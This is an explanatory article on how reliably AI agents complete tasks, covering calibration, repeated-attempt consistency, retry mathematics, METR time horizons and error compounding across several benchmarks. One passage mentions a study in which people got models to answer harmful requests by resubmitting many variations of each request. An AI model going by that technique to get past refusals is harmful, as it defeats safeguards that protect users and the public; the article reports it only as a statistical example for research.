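To find an agent's failures, a supervisor needs the agent to report lower confidence on them than on its successes, a property called discrimination. An agent can be well calibrated without it. Suppose an agent solves seven tasks out of ten and reports 70% confidence on every one. Its calibration is perfect, but a supervisor with time to check three results can't use the ratings to choose which three. Rabanser and colleagues measured discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher rating. Perfect separation scores 1, and random ratings would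 score about 0.5.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average, over all tasks, of the squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. If it reported 95% on its seven successes and 30% on its three failures, it would score 0.97. Its calibration would be slightly worse, but the supervisor could use its reported confidence to pick out the three failures.

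Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. A company that checks only the results its agent is least sure of could therefore still miss many failures.

#### Small gains overall

Rabanser and colleagues combined the measures into one reliability score and found that it rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They think τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

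The combined score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is itself an average of how consistent an agent's outcomes, sequence of actions and use of resources are, so getting the same result each time makes up only a ninth of the total. An agent that always succeeds but takes a different route each time loses points, even though the variation in route matters to an auditor but not to most customers. The scores for tool faults and format changes also had little room to rise because they were already near their maximum. These features of the score partly explain its flat trend. The separate result for outcome consistency is better evidence that agents still fail unpredictably, because it does not depend on the weighting.

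The combined score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still score well. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A language model judged these violations, which adds some uncertainty.

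The study has other limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what people ask agents to do, and it used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so each one accounts for almost four points of the average. Each model ran in only one harness per benchmark, and another harness might have produced a different profile. Running the models at zero temperature may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use, where developers often choose a higher temperature to get better answers.

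Newer models have also come out since the study. The Princeton group behind it maintains a public tracker, but Princeton University's *Key Findings* repeats the same conclusions for the same 24 months. The group has paused adding new models to its main agent leaderboard, according to Princeton University's *HAL*, so evidence about the models of late 2026 has to come from other tests.

### Everyday tasks and newer models

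ShellBench, the test of everyday assistant tasks, covers many of the newest models and also varies the harness. Its tasks come from patterns in more than 10 million requests that people made to personal AI assistants. The typical request is only 43 words, but the agent has to work through about 188 files, including emails, spreadsheets, receipts and chat logs. Some files are out of date or contradict one another, and a few are phishing attempts.

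*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced the first results in November, covering 53,100 runs by 12 models. The December version by Koc and colleagues covers 84,600 runs by 19 models in five harnesses. In each harness, each model tried each of the 100 tasks three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, except that one model was not tested in one harness.

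GPT-6 Astra scored highest, succeeding on 62.5% of single attempts. It solved 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times. These figures are averages over the harnesses and effort levels, but each set of three attempts used the same harness and effort level. The model failed all three attempts in about a quarter of these sets and had mixed results in another quarter.

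If GPT-6 Astra had a 62.5% chance on every task, like the erratic agent, it would have solved 94.7% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 24.4% all three times. If it always solved the same tasks, both figures would be 62.5%. The real results lie between these extremes, somewhat closer to the steady agent. Averaged over all models, single attempts succeeded 42.9% of the time. The models solved 59.9% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 26.5% all three times.

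Scores varied noticeably with the harness. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. For a typical model, the best and worst harnesses were 8.3 points apart. Among the five strongest models, changing the harness moved scores slightly more than changing the model did (9.6 points against 7.9). Rabanser and colleagues' study is therefore limited by its use of a single harness per benchmark. No harness was best for every model. Each harness also comes with its own instructions and tools, so the results do not show which part caused the difference.

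The effort setting also mattered for some models. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later release, passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest setting and 66.4% at its highest, the best result of any model at any setting. GPT-6 Astra gained only about four points between its lowest and highest settings. A reliability figure therefore applies to a model with one harness and effort setting, and a company that changes either should measure again.

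### Unreliable tools

Models with the same pass@k score can differ in reliability. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) ran 14 models, mostly from early 2026, three times on each of its 300 tasks. On office-style work and professional consultations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 82.9% of tasks at least once, so their pass@3 scores were equal. But Sonnet solved 67.8% of the tasks all three times, while Gemini solved only 57.8%.

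Consistency also depended on the kind of work. In tasks with video, images and documents, GPT-5.4 solved 55.5% at least once and 25.7% in all three runs, the highest pass^3 of any model tested on these tasks. Video was the least consistent category. On average, models solved only 37% of the video tasks in every run that they had solved at least once.

Ye and colleagues then tested three of the models with unreliable tools. Each call to a simulated service failed or stalled with a set probability, which they raised from zero to 60%. The agent might get a "too many requests" error, a general server error, or a delay of a few seconds. Pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, solving 56.5% of tasks in all three runs even at the highest fault rate.

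Rabanser and colleagues found, by contrast, that agents cope well with faulty tools, but they injected fewer faults and used a more forgiving measure. If faults reduce an agent's success rate on a task from 90% to 80%, the agent keeps 89% of its original rate, which looks robust. Its pass@3 barely changes, from 99.9% to 99.2%. But its pass^3, which matters to a user who needs every attempt to work, drops from 72.9% to 51.2%.

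Agents that operate ordinary desktop software show a similar gap. OSWorld tests agents on real programs, which they use by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a strong agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times.

| Test | Agent | Attempts per task | Solved at least once | Solved every time | Mixed results |
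|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 10 | about 78% | about 36% | about 42% |
| Claw-Eval, office work and consultations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 82.4% | 70.4% | 12.0% |
| Claw-Eval, office work and consultations | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 82.9% | 57.8% | 25.1% |
| Claw-Eval, video, images and documents | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 55.5% | 25.7% | 29.8% |
| ShellBench | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 75.1% | 48.8% | 26.3% |
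| ShellBench | average of all models | 3 | 59.9% | 26.5% | 33.4% |

The tests differ too much for a ranking, and they define a pass differently. In Claw-Eval, a run passes if it scores above 0.75 out of 1, while in ShellBench the agent must meet every criterion. In all of them, though, reporting only the share of tasks solved at least once would make an agent look much more reliable than a user would find it in repeated use.

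### Where the variation comes from

Mixed results can have causes other than an erratic agent. The instructions may be ambiguous, the computer may behave a little differently each time, or the grader may score the same work differently.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested some of these possibilities on OSWorld. They first removed the randomness from three smaller models' word choices and measured pass^3, the share of tasks a model solves three times in a row. It rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. If every run had now been identical, each model's pass^3 would have equaled its average success rate. All three still fell well short of that, so random word choice was only part of the cause.

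The models were also tested on desktops with cosmetic changes that had no bearing on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of tasks in all three runs when the desktop was unchanged, but only 55.7% when two of the three runs had such changes. GPT-5 dropped about four points, which may have been chance, and Kimi K2.5 was unaffected. So at least for Claude, some of the unreliability was brittleness, since small changes in the surroundings turned successes into failures.

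Ambiguous instructions caused more trouble. An agent may save a file under a sensible name that the grader doesn't expect on one run, then happen to pick the expected name on another. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check, while trying not to reveal how to do the task. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. Because they used the grading programs to write the new instructions, some of the gain may come from extra help. Still, real users also leave things out, and an agent that guesses what they meant will sometimes be wrong.

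Graders add their own variation. In ShellBench, a language model grades 90 of the 100 tasks against a list of criteria, typically seven or eight per task. Koc and colleagues had people repeat 278 of these single-criterion judgments, and the people agreed with the model on 89.9%. They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so in this sample the model was more often too strict than too lenient. The model graded each attempt only once, and Koc warns that some of the difference between attempts may come from the grading.

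Small judging errors add up quickly when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a satisfied criterion 2% of the time, at random, and a task has eight criteria. A perfect answer would then pass only 85% of the time, and three perfect answers would all pass only 62% of the time. Measured pass^3 can therefore be well below the agent's true reliability. If the judge instead makes the same mistake every time, the agent seems to fail consistently.

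Some failures also look worse in the totals than they would to a user. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that support its choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 picked the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they did not name all the required files. The grade is fair because the user had asked for the files, but many people would have been satisfied with the right restaurant.

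Tests graded by computer programs avoid the problem of an inconsistent judge. In one such test, *ScienceIDE*, agents repair or rebuild parts of large scientific programs, such as simulations of oceans or of gas around stars, and a hidden checker compares the numerical output with a reference. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 agents 85 hard tasks, each with a one-hour limit, and did not count crashes of the test equipment against the agents.

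For the 14 agents with at least three valid attempts at every task, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. This is about the same share as in ShellBench, although no language model grades the results here. Some of the variation may still come from the time limit, because a slow server can use up the few minutes an agent needs to finish.

The agents differed greatly in consistency. A Gemini model had mixed results on 33 of the 85 tasks, a Kimi model on 29, and OpenAI's Astra on only eight. Astra was also among the three best, with an average success rate of 63.1%. Since it nearly always got the same result on all three attempts, it must have failed roughly 30% of the tasks every time. It is about as close to the steady agent as any real system in these tests, and on most of the tasks it failed, another attempt would probably have failed too.

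## Random and systematic failures, and what retries can do about each

In the scientific programming test, another attempt would probably have solved more of the tasks that the Gemini model failed than of those Astra failed, because the Gemini model's results varied much more from run to run.

A random failure is one that a fresh attempt at the same task may well avoid. For example, an agent might search folders in an unlucky order and run out of time before it finds the right file. A systematic failure recurs because its cause is the same on every attempt, as when the agent has no permission to open the folder or always misreads a clause of a policy.

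The simplest response to a failure is a memory-free retry, in which the harness resets the task and restarts the agent with no information about earlier attempts. We assume for now that a reliable test can identify a successful attempt.

### The retry formula

The calculation for the erratic agent works for any success rate. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

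1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

At *p* = 0.5, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Reaching 95% takes 29 attempts at *p* = 0.1 and 299 at *p* = 0.01. At *p* = 0, no number of attempts helps. In practice, the line between random and systematic failure depends on how many attempts are available. With only three attempts, a task with *p* = 0.01 is hard to tell from an impossible one.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that *p* depends on the agent and the grader as well as the task. A stronger model or clearer instructions may raise *p* from zero to a useful level, but a retry with no memory of earlier attempts does not change it.

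The formula also requires attempts to be independent once the task and setup are fixed, a condition stated explicitly in *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work. An afternoon-long server outage breaks this condition because it spoils every attempt made during it. An attempt also breaks it by changing the data that the next attempt starts from. In Thinkingbox, a test of business tasks, Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) give every attempt a fresh copy of the database. A real company often cannot do this, so if the first attempt sends a customer the wrong refund, the second starts from a worse position.

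Fresh attempts at the same problem can turn out differently because small chance variations grow during a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. Some randomness can help. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature but only 20.4% at temperature zero, in the same harness.

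### The ceiling on retries

Because *p* varies between the tasks in a test, predicting the effect of retries requires applying the formula to each task and then averaging the results. Applying it to the average success rate overestimates the effect.

Milletarì and Kundu use an example in which an agent has *p* = 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and *p* = 0.8 on the rest, for an average success rate of 35%. Five attempts solve 67% of the harder tasks and almost all of the easier ones, or 75% overall, compared with 88% if every task had *p* = 0.35. The overall rate is lower because the agent solves most of the easier tasks quickly, so later retries are mostly on the harder ones.

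If a fifth of the tasks are impossible for an agent (*p* = 0), it can solve at most 80% of the full set, however many attempts it makes.

The research organisation METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, gives a real example in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It concerns GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average was 50%. The same average could have come from an agent with *p* = 0.5 on every task, but retries would have had a very different effect:

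| Attempts per task | Solved at least once if every task has *p* = 0.5 | Solved at least once with METR's thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 66.7% |

Six attempts bring the GPT-5 agent almost to its ceiling of two thirds, and most of the gain comes from the first two retries. The same division of tasks also helps users who need consistency, because the agent would solve about 34% of the tasks six times in a row, compared with under 2% if every task had *p* = 0.5.

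The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher than two thirds. METR normally makes six runs per task, and an agent with *p* = 0.1 fails all six more than half the time. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 failed on every run may therefore have been very hard for it rather than impossible. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual estimate of a task's error margin shrinks to zero when every run fails, which makes the result look certain when it is not.

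*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) illustrates the problem in a small coding model. The original agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Two modified versions of the agent, together making eight more runs on each of these 83 tasks, solved seven of them, in 10 of 664 runs. The modifications may not explain these successes. A task with *p* = 0.1 stays unsolved through eight runs 43% of the time, so a few late successes would be expected even from an unchanged agent. The other 76 tasks stayed unsolved through all 16 runs, but some of them could still have a success rate of several percent.

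### What thousands of attempts revealed

In *Large Language Monkeys*, the best-known experiment with large numbers of retries, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. They measured pass@k, which they call coverage. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems whose solutions require changes to a single file, each attempt was a full agent run, and they stopped at 250 attempts per problem.

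Coverage rose a great deal, but far less than it would have if every problem had been equally hard:

| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Expected if *p* were equal on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% after 250 | almost 100% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% after 10,000 | about 86% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 57% after 10,000 | almost 100% |

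Retrying with a cheaper model could also solve more problems for less money than a single attempt with a stronger one. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, solved 26.7% for $51.

For many models, coverage rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts. Brown and colleagues described the curves with a power law, a formula in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. This was puzzling because, on any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law.

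Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the spread of *p* explains the difference. They first confirmed on 128 mathematics problems that each problem does follow the retry formula. The share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts is then the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over all the problems. If the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average works out as

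1/(*k* + 1).

If each problem has a fixed chance *p* of being solved on any attempt, and *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every problem had *p* = 0.5, nine attempts would leave only 0.2%. Problems with very small *p* are rare in an even spread, but they make up nearly all of those left after many attempts. More generally, if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹, the unsolved share after *k* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ. When more problems have *p* near zero, *b* is smaller and the share falls more slowly.

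Schaeffer and colleagues also used the explanation to account for an exception. In a separate experiment, people tried to trick models into answering harmful requests by repeating each request in many variations. Success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Every request eventually worked on that model, so no group of near-impossible cases slowed the curve.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore estimates the spread of *p* from a modest number of attempts and uses it to forecast the effect of many more. The forecast depends on an assumption about the hardest tasks. If the spread is smooth, with no cluster of tasks at exactly zero, enough attempts will solve everything. *UpBench* (2025), which tests agents on real freelance jobs, instead assumes a cap below 100%, on the grounds that outside constraints make some jobs unachievable for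 the agent. A limited number of attempts cannot settle which assumption is right, because a task with *p* = 0 and one with *p* = 0.000001 both look like an unbroken run of failures.

In theory, a language model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write any solution, as Brown and colleagues note. But the Pythia models, which ranged from very small to moderate in size, solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen less code in training than the others. If so, unfamiliarity had lowered *p* so far that 10,000 attempts were too few to produce a solution.

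### How many failures are random in newer agents

The most useful figure for someone considering retries is the share of failed attempts that are on tasks the agent sometimes solves. Readers can calculate it from published scores. For the GPT-5 agent with METR's thirds, half of all attempts fail. Two thirds of those failures are on tasks the agent never solves, so retries could help with only the remaining third.

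Bjarnason and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified are similar. Devstral 2, a large coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 63.5% of problems on a single attempt and 76.2% within five attempts. About 65% of its failed attempts were therefore on problems it would fail five times in a row. For DeepSWE-preview, a smaller model that solved 34.4% on one attempt and 52.9% within five, the figure was 72%.

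Thinkingbox reports very different results. Li and colleagues ran 18 models, including some from summer 2026, 20 times on each of 507 tasks in areas such as shop orders, hotel bookings and car insurance. A program checked the final state of the database after each attempt. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, succeeded on 51.7% of attempts and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once. Only about 22% of its failures were on tasks it never solved, so retries could in principle have fixed most of the failures.

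Part of this contrast comes from the number of attempts, since a task is more likely to show mixed results over 20 attempts than over five. The kind of task probably matters too. An agent that understands the booking tools and usually follows the policy may get a different detail wrong each time, whereas an agent that cannot find the cause of a software bug may look in the wrong place on every attempt.

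A model's average score is a poor guide to how many of its failures are random and how many are systematic. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% on single attempts at the Thinkingbox tasks and solved 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged only nine points less, but solved 17.6% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B solved 10.9% in all 20.

Training can reduce random failures without much reducing systematic ones. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version that had received further training by trial and error on this kind of work. The further-trained version had a higher single-attempt success rate in all five business areas, by between 4 and 15 points. With 20 attempts per task, however, the two versions solved almost the same share of tasks. The training had mainly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes, so a single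 attempt achieved part of what the older version needed retries to achieve. Even in banking, which gained the most, the measured success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28, though some of these changes are due to chance.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a related way to divide errors. Bias is the error in a system's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. If a kitchen scale always reads 50 grams too high, its error is all bias. If it reads too high and too low equally often, its error is all variance, and averaging several readings will help. When error means the average squared distance from the correct answer,

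error = bias² + variance.

If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the target is always 1. An agent with success rate *p* has an average score of *p*, which misses the target by 1 − *p*, so its squared bias is (1 − *p*)². Its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The two add up to the failure rate, 1 − *p*, and variance makes up a fraction *p* of that total. If an agent never solves a task, all of its error on that task is bias.

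In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this kind of decomposition to study how AI models fail. They kept each model fixed and gave it the same question repeatedly, generally at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult multiple-choice science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repair on SWE-bench, and questions about how an AI should behave. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the formula designed for probabilities, but the squared version gave similar results. For software repair, they recorded which of the project's automatic tests each attempt passed.

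The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models reason longer on harder questions, so to control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts still had a clearly larger share of variance, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Making models larger did not reliably reduce this share. Among the Qwen3 models, it fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

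They also tested the effect of combining answers by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Bias did not change, but variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging four answers cut it to a quarter.

This suggests that repetition can help more on long runs than on short ones, provided that the starting state can be restored. But a task can show high bias without failing systematically. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1, squared bias accounts for 0.81 of the total error of 0.9. Averaging or voting would settle on the wrong answer, yet 29 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time, and a reliable check could pick it out.

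The results may not hold for newer models, because all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and developers have since trained models much more heavily on long tasks. Even where variance makes up a larger share of the error, systematic failures may also have increased in absolute terms. The formula also requires an agreed correct answer, which many real tasks lack.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure describes how success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects of many hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each AI agent about eight times per task, and fitted a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time:

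success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a human expert takes, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls. At *t* = *h* the success rate is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 80%. Time horizons measure task difficulty in human hours, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

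GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. A user cannot tell from that figure alone whether a second attempt at a two-hour task is worthwhile, but METR's breakdown into thirds provides that information, at least for that model.

Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons grew at about the same pace but were four to six times shorter, so an agent that completed hour-long tasks half the time reached 80% success only on tasks of 10 to 15 minutes. Much practical work requires a success rate far above 80%, and many users would prefer to know the 99% horizon.

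METR says it does not publish a 99% time horizon because telling 99% from 98% would take many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. Small choices in method would also change the result a lot. If just one task in a hundred had a faulty grader, a perfect agent would appear to succeed only 99% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but it has not measured this. Its current tasks have also become too easy to measure long horizons, and since May 2026 it has warned that those above 16 hours are unreliable. We can therefore learn little from the measure about how the strongest models of late 2026 behave on work that takes a person several days.

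### Why longer tasks fail more often

One explanation is that errors compound. If any error is fatal, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. But if the agent repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of fatal errors drops to 0.1% per step, and it completes the 100 steps 90% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this calculation in reverse to find how long a task an agent can complete. With a success rate of *q* per step and no repairs, an agent can complete ln(0.5)/ln(*q*) steps half the time, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising the success rate per step by 0.9 percentage points, which would barely change scores on a test of short tasks, therefore makes the feasible length ten times as long.

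#### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow from a simple rule in which an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Survival analysts call this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay the same way. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

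The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon by another factor of ten. An agent with a two-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

The model fitted METR's data about as well overall as METR's own curve, even though it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best LLM in Ord's data, it predicted that the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio was 0.25, within the margin of error.

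But people did not fit the pattern. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put it at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the curve might be an artefact of combining people of different ability. Combining tasks of different difficulty can produce the same effect. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on one kind of one-hour task and 10% on another, for an average of 50%. If the hazard on each kind is constant, its chances on two-hour tasks are 81% and 1%. The average is then 41%, rather than the 25% expected if all the tasks had the same hazard.

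In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula, in which the success rate on a task of length *t* is

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ).

As before, *h* is the 50% horizon. The hazard is constant when κ = 1 and declines as the task goes on when κ is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that κ was below 1 for every model, generally around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models failed less often at every task length, but their κ had hardly changed.

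For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ raises the chance of success on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. If that horizon is two hours, the chance of completing an eight-hour task rises from 6% under a constant hazard to 20% at κ = 0.6, while the 99% horizon shrinks from just under two minutes to about six seconds. METR's original curve fits the data slightly better than the new formula and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon twenty times higher. He concludes that nobody knows these horizons with any confidence.

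METR's split into thirds is further evidence against the simplest version of the half-life model. If all two-hour tasks carried the same risk for GPT-5, each would have *p* close to 0.5, and about 97% would show mixed results over six runs. Only about a third did. The hazard must therefore vary greatly between tasks of the same length, which produces the averaging that Ord described. The declining hazard may partly reflect this mixture, since METR compared short tasks with long ones and did not track the risk of failure within a run.

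*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by a writer with experience at METR, lists reasons besides accumulated chance errors. Long tasks more often require judgement, specialised know-how, and sensible use of time and computing resources. An agent that lacks the know-how will probably fail on every attempt, and one that habitually persists with a failing approach may too. Some failures on long tasks are therefore systematic, even if the agent rarely makes a mistake on any single step.

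#### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant by removing everything difficult from a long task except its length. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested first, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error when it answered without reasoning beforehand.

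The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of correct and incorrect ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. The models made more new errors when more of the earlier answers were wrong. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Very large models lost little accuracy when a long history was all correct, but still did worse when it contained errors.

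The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the earlier answers looked like. A related test gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, while large models that answered without reasoning failed after a handful. Since leading models now normally reason before they act, self-conditioning in this simple form is probably a smaller problem than it was. It may persist in messier work, because Sinha and colleagues also found it in tests of web browsing and household tasks, where the record contains an agent's actions as well as its answers.

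Because of self-conditioning, retrying without memory has an advantage that the formula leaves out. A fresh attempt starts without the earlier mistakes in its context, while an agent that carries on still has them there. Sinha and colleagues got a similar benefit within a single run by deleting earlier turns from the context.

#### Starting again or repairing

Agents have become better at repairing errors as they go. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released a year later. GPT-4 failed in 12 runs because it repeated an action that did not work, and o1 in only two, although o1's failures came from harder tasks. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4.

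Whether an agent does better to start again or repair its errors depends heavily on the length of the task. The agent from the earlier example, which makes an error on 1% of steps, completes a 100-step task 37% of the time without repairs. Five attempts raise its chance of at least one success to 90%, the same as a single attempt in which it repairs nine errors in ten. On a 1,000-step task without repairs, its chance is about 1 in 23,000, and it would need about 16,000 attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one success. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it succeeds 37% of the time in a single attempt, and five attempts raise its chance to 90%.

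## How agents use trial and error

An agent that retries a task without any memory of earlier attempts gets another chance but no new information. Agents can instead learn from a failure by repeating a call to see if a fault has cleared, reading an error message, or keeping notes on an earlier attempt. Developers also use trial and error during training, where it changes the model itself.

### Repeating a failed call

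Some failures, such as a busy server or a dropped connection, have nothing to do with the agent's work. The harness can wait a moment and repeat the call, often without involving the model. If the repeat works, the fault was temporary, and if several repeats fail, it is probably lasting. Either way, the agent learns nothing about whether its work is correct.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a rule of this kind on 102 software problems with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small coding model. They planted faults in the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent works, and in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. When a call failed with a recognised error, the harness made up to two more calls, waiting one second before the first and two before the second. It repeated the original command only if the command was on a short list of harmless queries.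 Otherwise it ran a simple check, such as looking up which folder the agent was in. This caution makes sense because a connection can drop after a command has run but before the reply arrives, so repeating a refund, for example, could pay the customer twice.

Every temporary fault that triggered the rule, 15 in Git and 102 in the sandbox, cleared within the two automatic calls. This was bound to happen, because the researchers had set these faults to end after one failed Git call or two failed sandbox calls, so three calls in total were always enough. In 101 other runs, the sandbox had failed permanently, and both automatic calls failed every time. Without the rule, the same model also recovered from all 102 temporary sandbox faults by making further calls itself. The rule made no significant difference to the number of problems solved. With temporary sandbox faults, the model solved 46 problems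 with the rule and 49 without it. With Git faults, it solved 52 with the rule and 53 without it.

A temporary fault and a lasting one can produce the same error message, so an agent may give up too early or too late. Chen and colleagues saw both mistakes in a larger experiment with eight models. When agents had a tool for requesting human help, they ended ten runs by asking about a sandbox fault that would have cleared after two calls, and they submitted no code in any of the ten. Without the tool, giving up too late was the bigger problem. When agents could not remove an obstacle, such as a read-only disk, they had seen enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% they continued until they had used all 80 steps. The help tool reduced that share to 6.6%.

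### Correcting the work within an attempt

When the agent's own work is at fault, repeating the same call is useless, and the agent needs some sign of what to change. Suppose it has to write a function that splits a restaurant bill. The instructions require shares in whole cents that add up to the bill and differ by at most one cent. Any spare cents go to the people at the end of the list. The agent can write and run its own tests before it submits the function to a grader:

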